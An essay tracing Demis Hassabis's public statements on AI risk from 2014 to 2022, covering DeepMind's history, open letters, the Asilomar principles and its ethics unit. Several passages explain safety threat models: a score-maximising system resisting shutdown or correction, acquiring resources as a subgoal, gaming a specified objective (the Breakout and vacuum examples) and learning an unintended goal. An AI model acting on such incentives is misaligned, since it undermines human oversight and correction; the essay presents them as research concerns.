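# Demis Hassabis's public views on AI risk and safety, 2014 to 2022

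## Hassabis, DeepMind and the debate about AI risk in 2014

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. From its founding, DeepMind aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Between the sale and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, few people were as prominent as Hassabis in both building toward AGI and saying that it carried serious risks.

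He later won a quarter of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2, an AI model that he and John Jumper used to predict the structure of virtually all known proteins, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Demis Hassabis*. He ran DeepMind until 5 August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the move would free Hassabis to work on the future of AGI, which he now felt was "close at hand". Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that a flagship model was months late and that senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic, which the messages to staff had not mentioned.

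### From chess to DeepMind

Hassabis came to AI through games. At 13 he ranked second in the world among chess players his age, according to a 2019 article by the journalist Hal Hodson in The Economist's magazine 1843 (Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*). At 17 he coded Theme Park, an amusement park simulation that sold 15 million copies. He took a computer science degree at Cambridge and in 1998 founded a game studio, Elixir. Its most ambitious game tried to simulate the politics of a whole country, but the released version was much reduced and got lukewarm reviews. He closed the studio in 2005.

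He then began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, on memory and imagination. One of his papers showed that people with amnesia also struggle to imagine new experiences. The journal Science named this line of research one of its ten breakthroughs of 2007, according to the Royal Society's *Sir Demis Hassabis CBE FREng FRS*, though Hodson notes that an Australian team questioned the findings in 2018. The doctorate was a means to creating AGI. Hassabis said in The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) that for anyone trying to do so it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint".

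Worry about where this might lead was present before the company existed, and the clearest record of it comes from Shane Legg, a New Zealander who became DeepMind's co-founder. On 31 October 2009 Legg, then a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, spoke to about fifty people at Birkbeck College on "Machine Super Intelligence". The outline in the announcement, *Machine super intelligence 31st October* (2009), ran from the definition of intelligence to the question of whether building such a machine was a good idea. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, reported the final slide in detail. Legg assumed three things about the early 2020s:

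- desktop computers would run at a petaflop, a million billion operations a second;
- researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and replicated deep belief networks, an early type of layered neural network;
- neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

If so, many groups would be working on brain-like designs for AGI, and the promising ones would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. An almost human-level program might then become superintelligent quite suddenly. But Legg forecast that by the early 2020s there would be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", the name at the time for research into AI that stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes.

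Wood saw two possible responses. Moving researchers from AGI to safety seemed very hard to him, because AGI research was going on independently in many countries, and counting on AGI to arrive late seemed reckless. A reader, Dirk Bruere, replied that people could probably make AI friendly only once they understood AGI, which might be too late.

In his 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby traces the bond between Hassabis and Legg to a lecture on superintelligent machines that Legg gave in 2009. He probably means the Birkbeck talk. If so, it is odd that within about a year the two had founded just the sort of group that the scenario warned about, one building AGI on ideas taken from the brain.

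Hassabis announced that aim in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference about machines that might improve themselves beyond human understanding. He argued that programmers had failed to write down all the rules of thought by hand, and that copying the brain's physical wiring was like trying to understand Excel by examining a computer's transistors. Two days earlier, he had told The Kurzweil Library that the copying method was at least fifty years from producing AGI. He proposed borrowing the brain's general methods instead, such as replay, in which the brain goes over its experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them.

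Hodson's account of the talk covers method and ambition but doesn't mention danger, and the same is true of the interview. So the evidence of concern in these two years comes more from Legg than from Hassabis. Hodson also says that Hassabis gave the talk largely to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference. Thiel had said a year earlier that his great fear was that the Singularity would come too slowly, and he later supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. Hodson calls the talk "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", but a forum list of the recordings, *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), gives a different title and shows that Legg also spoke.

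Hassabis officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend since his schooldays. Its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis meant the second part fairly literally, telling the Observer that he expected AGI to master subjects including cancer, climate change, energy and macroeconomics.

### What the Atari player showed

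The main technique was reinforcement learning, which Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined as learning by trial and error "solely from rewards or punishments". DeepMind's best-known early example was a program that taught itself to play games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The program received only the pixels on the screen, the controls and the score (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015, *From Pixels to Actions*), and nobody told it what a ball or a wall was.

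For each screen *s* and each possible move *a*, a neural network estimated how many points would eventually follow. Call that estimate Q(*s*, *a*). After every move the program adjusted the estimate toward

*r* + γ · max Q(*s′*, *a′*),

where *r* is the reward the program has just received and the second term is its own best estimate for the next screen, *s′*. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so that distant points count for a little less than immediate ones. Mostly the program picked the move with the highest estimate, and occasionally it picked one at random, so that it kept stumbling on things it had not tried. It also stored past moments and trained on them again, much like the replay in Hassabis's 2010 talk. With one design and one set of settings it reached a level comparable to a professional games tester across 49 games.

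In Breakout the player moves a bat along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball into a wall of blocks. The program learned to send the ball into the space behind the wall, where it rebounded and broke block after block. The designers had not programmed this tactic; the program found it while learning to increase the score they had specified.

Hassabis liked to cite the trick as proof of the method's power. It also illustrates a worry about such systems, which is that people can choose a score without foreseeing what a system will do to raise it. That does no harm in Breakout, because the player wants the points anyway. Outside games, somebody has to decide what counts as success, and Hodson gives an example of two measures that conflict: carbon dioxide in the air for the climate, and share price for an oil company. Getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend is the problem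 of value alignment.

The control problem is how to keep a very capable system under human direction and able to be corrected. It hardly arose with the Atari player, since anyone could turn the program off and nothing in the program represented an off switch. A far more capable system that was maximising a score and understood its own situation would have a reason to keep people away from the switch, because it could not score once it was off. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people in nearly all intellectual tasks. The usual argument for expecting superintelligence is that an AGI could improve its own design, and each improvement would make the next one easier. Hodson criticised this argument as resting on "untested presumptions".

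The Atari player's limits also supported the sceptics' case. Hodson writes that if the bat had been even slightly higher on the screen, the program would have failed until it had gone through thousands more rounds of training.

### Opinion in 2014

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book, which became a bestseller, compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. But Bostrom told John Thornhill of the Financial Times that it would be a tragedy if nobody ever developed superintelligence (Thornhill (2016), in *Artificial intelligence*). He based his case for acting early more on the stakes than on when superintelligence might arrive. He argued that losing the entire future would be so bad that work on the control problem was worth doing whether the risk was 1 per cent or 80 per cent.

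Famous people outside the field gave blunter warnings. On 2 August 2014 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

Many AI researchers thought all this was premature. That November Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had Musk to dinner with several colleagues, including Yann LeCun, who led the company's AI laboratory. Metz (2018) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that they spent the meal trying to talk Musk out of his fears, but failed. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was still arguing in 2018 that current systems were so limited that spending much time on superintelligence made no sense. He said the idea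 of worrying about it now was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

Bostrom divided his critics into people who thought the control problem easy or imaginary and people who thought it hopeless, and he observed that neither group saw any reason to work on it. This criticism is fair, but it overlooks a more difficult objection, similar to one Bruere had raised in 2009, that researchers may not be able to do much useful safety work on machines whose design nobody yet knows. Bostrom's argument from the high stakes does not answer this objection because it depends on early work being helpful, and in 2014 there was little evidence for or against that.

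The sceptics had less reason to be confident about timelines than they thought. Bostrom's book cited the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2050. In 2014 experts expected a machine to need about another decade to beat the best human players at the board game Go, but DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in March 2016. Two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, LeCun had called the existence of such a machine unlikely. One board game provides little evidence about AGI, but specialists had misjudged how soon a machine would master it.

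Hassabis did not fit well into any of these groups. He was building the technology that Bostrom and Musk feared, with a co-founder who had given the Halloween talk. Most of the researchers he worked among found the subject embarrassing. He later told Metz that he considered both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme.

### Public events, 2014 to 2022

Many of the dates below come from Hodson, Metz and Nobel Prize Outreach. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI and other technologies.

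| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind for $600 million |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| August 2014 | Musk compares AI to nuclear weapons |
| January 2015 | FLI holds its Puerto Rico conference and publishes an open letter on AI research |
| February 2015 | DeepMind publishes the Atari player's results on 49 games |
| December 2015 | Musk and others launch OpenAI |
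| January 2016 | DeepMind reveals that AlphaGo has beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in Seoul |
| January 2017 | FLI holds its Asilomar conference in California, which Hassabis attends |
| October 2017 | DeepMind launches a research unit called Ethics & Society |
| July 2018 | FLI publishes a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human deciding on each attack |
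| November 2018 | Google announces that it will absorb DeepMind's health division |
| 2020 | Hassabis and Jumper present AlphaFold2 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

### Three kinds of evidence

Hassabis's beliefs in these years have to be inferred from his public statements, what he signed or launched, and his private negotiations with Google.

Hassabis's interviews and lectures are dated records of his own words, but DeepMind managed its press closely. Hodson writes that the company feared scaring the public with the prospect of AGI, and that researchers needed layers of internal approval before submitting a paper. Good publicity was also one of the few forms of leverage Hassabis had over Google. His reassuring remarks may therefore reflect either his own beliefs or company policy, and it is impossible to tell which from the remarks alone. His alarming remarks deserve more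 weight because they ran against his interest.

Signatures and launches are on the public record, but they commit people to little. An open letter doesn't bind its signatories, and even a specific promise can be dropped when the parent company changes its plans. In 2016 Suleyman wrote that patient data held by DeepMind's health division would "at no stage" be linked with Google accounts, products or services. Two years later Google took over the division. DeepMind replied that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent, but it seemed to Hodson that the promise had been broken. One member of the division's independent review panel had already resigned, reportedly because he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight.

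The private negotiations should be the strongest evidence of Hassabis's views, because he was asking Google for what could be a major concession, but they are also the hardest to check. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but not to Hassabis, who refused several requests. The central claim, that Google signed over control of any future AGI to an Ethics Board, comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deal.

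Mallaby had access to Hassabis that Hodson lacked, speaking with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, quotes his story that Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to build a safe superintelligence together. The story may well be true, but its obvious source is Hassabis himself, and at least some of the conversations took place after ChatGPT's release, when he was describing the competition with OpenAI as "wartime".

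## What he said about the risk in interviews and lectures

In these years, Hassabis described his views on risk most fully in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford's book of interviews with AI researchers. When Ford asked about the fears of Musk and Bostrom, Hassabis said he had talked to both men a lot and that they were more nuanced in person than in their soundbites. He placed himself "in the middle".

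### The argument in 2018

Put in order, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI will be the most beneficial thing ever to happen to humanity. The technology itself is neutral, and the results depend on how people design it, use it and share the gains.
2. Some of the dangers are technical all the same. The control problem and value alignment both need a lot more research.
3. That research has only just become practical. Five years earlier it was close to philosophy, because no system did anything interesting. Now researchers have AlphaGo and a few others to take apart.
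4. These are black-box systems, meaning that people can observe the outputs but do not understand the workings inside. Interpretability, the research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained system, will change that for most of them within a decade.
5. Better understanding will show people how to control the systems and where their mathematical limits lie, and that could lead to best practices and protocols.

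So he was "very confident" that people would manage the risks.

Hassabis's argument is strongest on timing. Like Bruere in 2009, he in effect accepted that safety work depends on understanding real systems, but he bet that researchers would learn enough from simpler ones in time. His move from understanding to control is weaker, because engineers can know why a system does something and still have no way to stop it without spoiling what the system does well.

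Hassabis told Ford that some long-term problems were so hard that people should think about them well before they needed the answers. He was confident that human ingenuity would solve them if enough people around the world worked on them.

He also said that he would be "quite pessimistic" about the world if AI were not coming. He named climate change, Alzheimer's disease and clean water, and said he could not see where the global coordination and resources to deal with such problems would come from. On this view, delaying AI would also delay progress on these problems, which helps to explain why he wanted to build AGI even though he took the danger seriously. But in the same interview he said that any rules for AI had to be international and would not work if some countries refused them. He was counting on AI to make up for a lack of global coordination, even though making AI safe would itself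 require that coordination. These positions are consistent if countries can agree on AI more easily than on the climate, but he gave Ford no reason to think so, and he compared the two problems himself.

### Who sets the goal

Hassabis had been more reassuring in February 2016, a month before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. He told the Observer that human-level AI was "decades away" and that an AI system "doesn't create its own goal". He thought people outside the field misjudged the technology, and he described meeting Hawking, the most famous of the worried outsiders. He told the story again in the DeepMind podcast episode *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (2022), presented by the mathematician Hannah Fry. Both accounts are his own, so they are poor evidence of what Hawking thought of the conversation.

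Hassabis complained about outsiders again in 2018, when he told Ford that many fears held by people not "at the coalface" would fade as understanding improved. This is not a very good argument, because Legg worked as closely on AI as anyone and had still given the Halloween talk.

Musk objected that "assistance" was the wrong word for an intelligence far superior to our own. An assistant takes instructions because the person giving them can check the work and overrule it, and that person may be unable to do either if the assistant is much more capable. Hassabis came nearest to answering in July 2022, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that, given a choice, he would first build systems that were not conscious and were "just tools", until people understood them better. That doesn't answer Musk's objection, because how hard a system is to control depends on how capable it is and what goal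 it has. The Atari player had no inner life and still found a tactic nobody had planned, and Hassabis himself believed a system could be very capable without feeling anything.

Bostrom worried about goals that people set badly. A system that pursues such a goal very competently does damage without inventing a goal of its own, so the Observer remark could be true without being reassuring. By March 2022 Hassabis was saying something similar. He told Fry that whatever goal people give a system acts as an incentive, and that as systems become more general, the goal becomes almost a system of values. People would then have to decide how the system should weigh side effects and, if its aim was to keep humans happy, which humans and what happiness meant. He wanted help from philosophers and social scientists.

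Later that year, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, described systems that learned the wrong goal even though their designers had specified the right one. In one example, an agent in a simulated landscape gains points for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and loses points for mistakes. During training, it has an expert partner that always takes the correct route. The agent learns to follow the partner and scores well.

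Two different goals would produce that behaviour. If *R* is the number of points earned in training, then

*R*(visit the spheres in the correct order) = *R*(follow the partner),

so the score gives the agent no reason to learn one goal over the other. The researchers then swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses.

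Hassabis was right in a narrow sense, since the agent had not invented a goal from nothing. But it competently pursued a goal that nobody had given it, and the scoring was not at fault. Visiting spheres in the wrong order is harmless, and the example is little evidence of how often this would happen in a powerful system. It does show that good training scores can't establish which goal a system has learned. Examining the system's internals might, so Hassabis's optimism depends even more on his forecast about black boxes.

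### Racing and pausing

He sounded more worried among people who were worried themselves. At the Asilomar conference on 7 January 2017, he spoke in the morning session on creating human-level AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's programme, and in the afternoon he joined Musk, Bostrom and six others for a panel on superintelligence. All nine thought superintelligence was possible. When they discussed whether it would actually happen, everyone said yes except Bostrom, who said "probably", and Musk, who was joking, according to Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*.

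The Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* includes a rough transcription of Hassabis's remarks on what to do. He suggested that the most capable developers should agree on safety procedures, or perhaps agree to verify their systems even if it took three years. He saw coordination as a core challenge because he wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut safety work that didn't make a system more capable and might even make it less so. He expected coordination between governments to be especially hard. He also thought people had given too little thought to how many such AIs there should be and who would set their goals.

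Bostrom was less hopeful about agreement. He told the panel that the advantages of being first were so large that he found it very hard to see how development could go slowly. His best suggestion was to ensure that whoever was in front had a big enough lead to slow down for a few months. Hassabis's plan would gain years instead of months, but it requires rivals to trust one another, while Bostrom's requires only that one of them be well ahead.

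In 2018 Ford asked Hassabis whether China might gain an advantage in AI. Hassabis answered that it was not "a race in that sense", because the researchers knew one another, collaborated and published openly. This can be reconciled with what he said at Asilomar, where he was talking about the final approach to superintelligence rather than the present. Still, his tone differed a lot for remarks made less than two years apart. His audience at Asilomar already took the danger seriously, while Ford was writing for the general public, so some of the variation in what Hassabis said probably comes from the audience rather than a change of mind.

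Slowing down came up again in the 2022 podcast, when Fry asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to pause at any point. Hassabis said "Potentially". He thought that as AGI came near, the best course might be to stop pushing performance and analyse the systems in minute detail, perhaps even proving mathematically what they could and could not do. He imagined the world's best scientists gathering to help, like the superheroes in the Avengers films, and had already mentioned the idea to the mathematician Terence Tao. He would watch for signs such as a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that held up, or a system choosing its own problem to solve.

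The plan is appealing but has some obvious flaws. The signs might appear only when it was too late to act on them. If the mathematics was more pressing than anything else Tao could be doing, as Hassabis suggested, it is unclear why that work should wait. A pause at DeepMind also would not stop anyone else.

Hassabis used that last argument a year later. He declined to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He said that it would stop only those who signed, that the whole world, including China, would have to take part, and that nobody could monitor it. He added that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, so a lone programmer might afterwards have a data centre's computing power at home. This objection to the letter is reasonable, but it also applies to a long pause of the kind he had described to Fry.

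By 2026 Hassabis thought the race had begun. In a talk at Stanford (transcript in McDowell, 2026), he called the competition possibly the most ferocious there had ever been, and said he had been very worried about such a race ten and fifteen years earlier. He described it as a prisoners' dilemma in which every company knows it can gain an advantage over the others by skipping the time-consuming work of making its system safer. He said that, given a magic wand, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the shared European physics laboratory, even if it took ten years longer.

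That July he proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the one that polices Wall Street brokers. Companies would at first volunteer their models for safety testing up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reported. This is recognisably what he had asked for at Asilomar in 2017, though he had then talked about three years of verification. The two periods are not fully comparable, because in 2017 he was thinking of systems close to superintelligence and the 30 days would apply to any leading model, but the difference gives some idea of how much time for testing he thought competition had left.

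### Sharper warnings in 2022

His public tone had hardened before ChatGPT was released. In the Fridman interview, published on 1 July 2022, he said that large language models were not ready for release at scale, because developers did not understand them well enough and lacked the tools to analyse and restrain them. He remained very confident, though, that those tools would be developed. He thought an AI system should probably always identify itself as one. He also dismissed a Google engineer's belief that one of the company's language models was sentient, saying that no existing system had a trace of consciousness.

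In an interview with TIME published in January 2023, Hassabis said that AI was "on the cusp" of being able to make tools that could deeply damage civilisation, and he urged his competitors to be more careful. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, reversing an old Facebook motto. He compared some of the people working on AI to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

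TIME does not date the conversation, and the article discusses ChatGPT's success in December 2022, so Hassabis may or may not have been reacting to it when he gave the warning. A call for everyone to slow down would have suited DeepMind once a rival had a hugely popular chatbot and DeepMind's own, Sparrow, was still unreleased. The Fridman interview is better evidence of what he believed, because he gave it before DeepMind faced that pressure.

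DeepMind acted less cautiously than Hassabis spoke. In early 2022 it published its Chinchilla research, which showed that many leading models had been trained inefficiently and explained how to get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that an internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies could use the work. One reason DeepMind went ahead was that "we weren't the only people to know", which is much the same reasoning that drives the race he warned about.

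Most of his view stayed the same from 2016 to 2022. He expected enormous benefits and thought the technical problems were real but solvable. He had called for coordination as early as Asilomar. The biggest change was in whom he criticised. In 2016 and 2018 he criticised outsiders for worrying too much, but by the TIME interview he was criticising insiders who he thought weren't worried enough.

He did change his mind about open publication. In 2018 he had cited it as a reason not to think of AI as a race with China. He now told TIME that developers had to start thinking about "freeloaders" who read the research without contributing any, including nation states he declined to name, and he suggested that open publication might soon have to end.

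### How two forecasts fared

His estimate of when AGI would arrive shortened quickly. In 2016 he said it was "decades away", which implied the late 2030s at the earliest. In March 2022 he told Fry that he would not be very surprised to see it in the next decade or two. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he stood by a 50 per cent chance by the end of the decade, as reported in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. In the Stanford talk he said that AGI was only a few years away. The year is garbled in the transcript, but he seems to have said 2030, plus or minus one. He gave that talk on 22 May 2026, going by The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026), which also quotes him as saying that humanity had "little margin for error" over the next decade.

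If he is right about 2030, the 2016 forecast was at least six years too long. He told the Stanford audience that probably his only scientific surprise in fifteen years was how well transformers, the neural networks behind chatbots, worked for language. That fits what he told Ford in 2018, that several milestones, including better language understanding, were still a long way off.

But Legg told Fry in February 2022 that he had always put the odds of AGI by around 2030 at about even. If so, when Hassabis was telling newspaper readers "decades" in 2016, his co-founder thought there was about an even chance of AGI within fourteen years. They may have disagreed, but Hassabis's answer is also the sort one would expect from a company afraid of frightening the public.

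In 2018 Hassabis forecast that most AI systems would no longer be black boxes by 2028. He expected understanding to catch up because researchers had barely begun to work on it, but by his own account this was going badly. In 2022 he told Fridman that developers did not understand language models well enough to release them widely. At Stanford in 2026, he said that progress was running ahead of understanding, and that leading scientists would not agree on even a short list of the checks that AI needed. The Decoder reported the same concern in his July proposal. The systems he had wanted to analyse in 2018 played board games, and he seems not to have allowed for how much AI systems would change in the meantime.

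## What he signed and launched: open letters, principles, an ethics unit and the weapons pledge

In 2018 Hassabis told Ford that the control problem needed much more research. A written agenda for that research had by then existed for three years, and it came out of a conference he had helped to organise.

### Puerto Rico and the 2015 letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three DeepMind founders on the eleven-member scientific organising committee. The organisers admitted no journalists and used Chatham House rules, under which nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. Hassabis spoke on the Sunday morning about how and when people might create human-level AI. The institute posted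 slides from the other two speakers in that session but none from him, so nothing he said in Puerto Rico is on record. His talk may not have dealt with danger, because the programme left questions about machines' goals to the afternoon, when Bostrom and Musk spoke.

The conference led to an open letter. By 11 January more than 70 people had signed it, including Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They neither asked anyone to slow down nor took on any duties themselves.

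That made the letter easy to sign. The signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include LeCun and Etzioni, who thought the fears premature, as well as Bostrom, Musk and Hawking. AI Magazine printed the letter that December as Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues' *Letter to the Editor* (2015), with Hassabis sixth of ten named authors. Those ten are the first ten names on the institute's list, in the same order, so his being named is weak evidence that he wrote any of it.

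There is better evidence that he engaged with the research agenda published alongside the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, thank him, among others, for feedback. They explain that a proof about an AI system's behaviour has the form

if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ,

where φ is what the designers assume about the world and ψ is what they require of the system. The proof can be correct and the system can still do harm, either because the world does not match φ or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as it can. It empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. This resembles the Breakout tactic, except that the owner ends up with a dirty floor.

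In their long-term section on control, Russell and colleagues started with the off-switch problem and added that a system with a reason to resist being switched off would have the same reason to resist being given a different task. They called a system without this tendency "corrigible" and thought researchers might be able to design goals that produce one. Gathering resources is another likely subgoal, since information, safety and freedom of action help with almost any task.

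One of their suggestions was to study how discounting the future affects this second subgoal. In the Atari player's formula, the discount is γ. With γ at 0.99, a point fifty moves away counts for about 0.6 of a point now, and with γ at 0.9 it counts for about 0.005. A system with the lower γ has much less reason to spend fifty moves collecting resources first. It would also be bad at anything that needs patience, so lowering γ is of limited use as a safeguard.

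Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible chance of superintelligence was enough to justify modest spending on research, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. They did not say that superintelligence was likely.

In February 2016, Hassabis reassured the Observer that an AI system "doesn't create its own goal". But the agenda he had commented on in draft explained how a system with a harmless goal could acquire subgoals that nobody gave it, such as staying switched on. He may not have endorsed everything in the draft, but he had very probably come across this argument, and he left it out when speaking to the newspaper.

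After the letter, Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, according to GeekWire, and the institute awarded research grants. The programme in Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, shows that by January 2017 the institute had enough grant recipients to fill a two-day workshop on subjects including value learning, verification and control.

### The Asilomar principles

The workshop came just before FLI's second conference, at Asilomar in California. The organisers had collected existing proposals for managing AI, condensed them into a list of principles and revised it after surveying invitees. Small groups rewrote the list again at the conference. The organisers then kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Such a high threshold favours principles worded so that hardly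 anyone could object to them.

Hassabis signed the principles. GeekWire and The Irish Times' *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk endorse new AI code* both name him as an endorser, along with Musk and Hawking, and The Irish Times also names LeCun. More than 1,500 people had signed by the end of January, according to CSER (2017).

The fifth principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), on races, is that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Races were also Hassabis's main worry on the superintelligence panel at the Asilomar conference. But the principle does not define the standards, assign anyone to check them, or give guidance to a team whose rival refuses to cooperate.

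The nineteenth principle says that people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", since there is no consensus on them. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed but told FLI that this principle bothered him. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was coming very soon, and he was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied in effect that cryptographers routinely plan for the worst case, and that people who prepare for very capable AI lose little if it never arrives. Hassabis did not share Weld's objection, because his company existed to build AGI.

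The last two principles are more demanding. The first requires strict safety and control measures for systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. The second is that people should develop superintelligence only to serve ethical ideals that most of the world holds, and to benefit everyone rather than one state or organisation. Taken literally, the second principle would have limited what Google could do with any superintelligence DeepMind built. It is also close to what Hassabis privately wanted from the Ethics Board. But the principles did not bind Google, even though Hassabis had signed them.

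California's legislature later took up a resolution that reproduced the principles, which LegiScan carries.

The letter and the principles show that Hassabis publicly supported research into keeping AI under control by January 2015 and opposed a race that cut corners on safety by January 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT. But they are poor evidence of what he would give up for either aim. LeCun, who ran a competing laboratory and thought the fears exaggerated, also endorsed both documents. If people who disagree about whether a danger is real can sign the same text without changing their plans, signing it requires little of them.

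The usual reply is that the signatures were meant to make safety a respectable subject and did so. This is partly true. Russell and colleagues felt they had to contest the label "anti-AI" in the agenda itself, which suggests how other researchers saw the subject in 2015. A student who wanted to work on the control problem could now point to a letter signed by the heads of leading laboratories. Hassabis's name was especially useful because nobody could call the head of DeepMind hostile to AI.

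Viktoriya Krakovna's career fits the reply well. A co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, she was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard when she helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, according to the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Two years later she spoke at Asilomar as a DeepMind researcher. The signatures probably helped, though their effect is hard to separate from that of Musk's money, Bostrom's book and the shock of AlphaGo. Respectability also required little of the laboratories and made it easier for them to hire people like Krakovna.

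### DeepMind Ethics & Society

On 3 October 2017 DeepMind launched its own ethics research unit. Its leaders were Sean Legassick, a technology consultant who had attended both FLI conferences, and Verity Harding, who had led public policy for Google's European business. The unit had eight staff, and DeepMind planned to triple that within a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2017). Six outside fellows advised it, including Bostrom, the climate diplomat Christiana Figueres and James Manyika, then at the consultancy McKinsey.

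*Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) gave the unit two aims: helping the people who build AI to act ethically, and helping society to foresee and steer the technology's effects. It cited as models Julia Angwin's investigation of racism in criminal justice algorithms, and work by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo on AI's wider social consequences. It did not mention AGI or superintelligence. Bostrom was among the fellows, so the unit had not ruled these subjects out, but the emphasis was on harms that AI was already doing. That made sense for a company that had just been through a public controversy over patient data.

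It also suggests that the unit is better evidence of DeepMind's public priorities than of Hassabis's own worries. Legassick and Harding wrote that "technology is not value neutral". A year later Hassabis told Ford that it was value neutral. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, since both views leave designers with a good deal of responsibility. But it is odd for a company's head to contradict the founding statement of its ethics unit so directly, and the contradiction may mean that he had little to do with writing the statement.

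The unit had no reported power to stop a project. It was also separate from the Ethics Board that Google had promised in 2014. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) made this distinction and reported that the board had met in early 2016, but that its members and subjects were still unknown. The unit was more visible than the board. It planned to publish research from 2018, according to IBTimes UK, and the day after the launch the Royal Society (2017) announced a series of public lectures with DeepMind on AI and its implications for society.

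Harding was still the unit's co-lead when she appeared in a DeepMind podcast episode, *AI for everyone*, whose notes recommend an exhibition running until October 2020. There is little public trace of the unit after that. DeepMind later had a much bigger AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people. In August 2026 Google was moving that team into its global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbyists, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models.

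### The promise on weapons

Hassabis went further on weapons than on any other issue. As one condition of the 2014 sale, Google reportedly agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. The contract is not public, so it is unclear what counted as DeepMind's technology, how long the ban lasted or who could enforce it.

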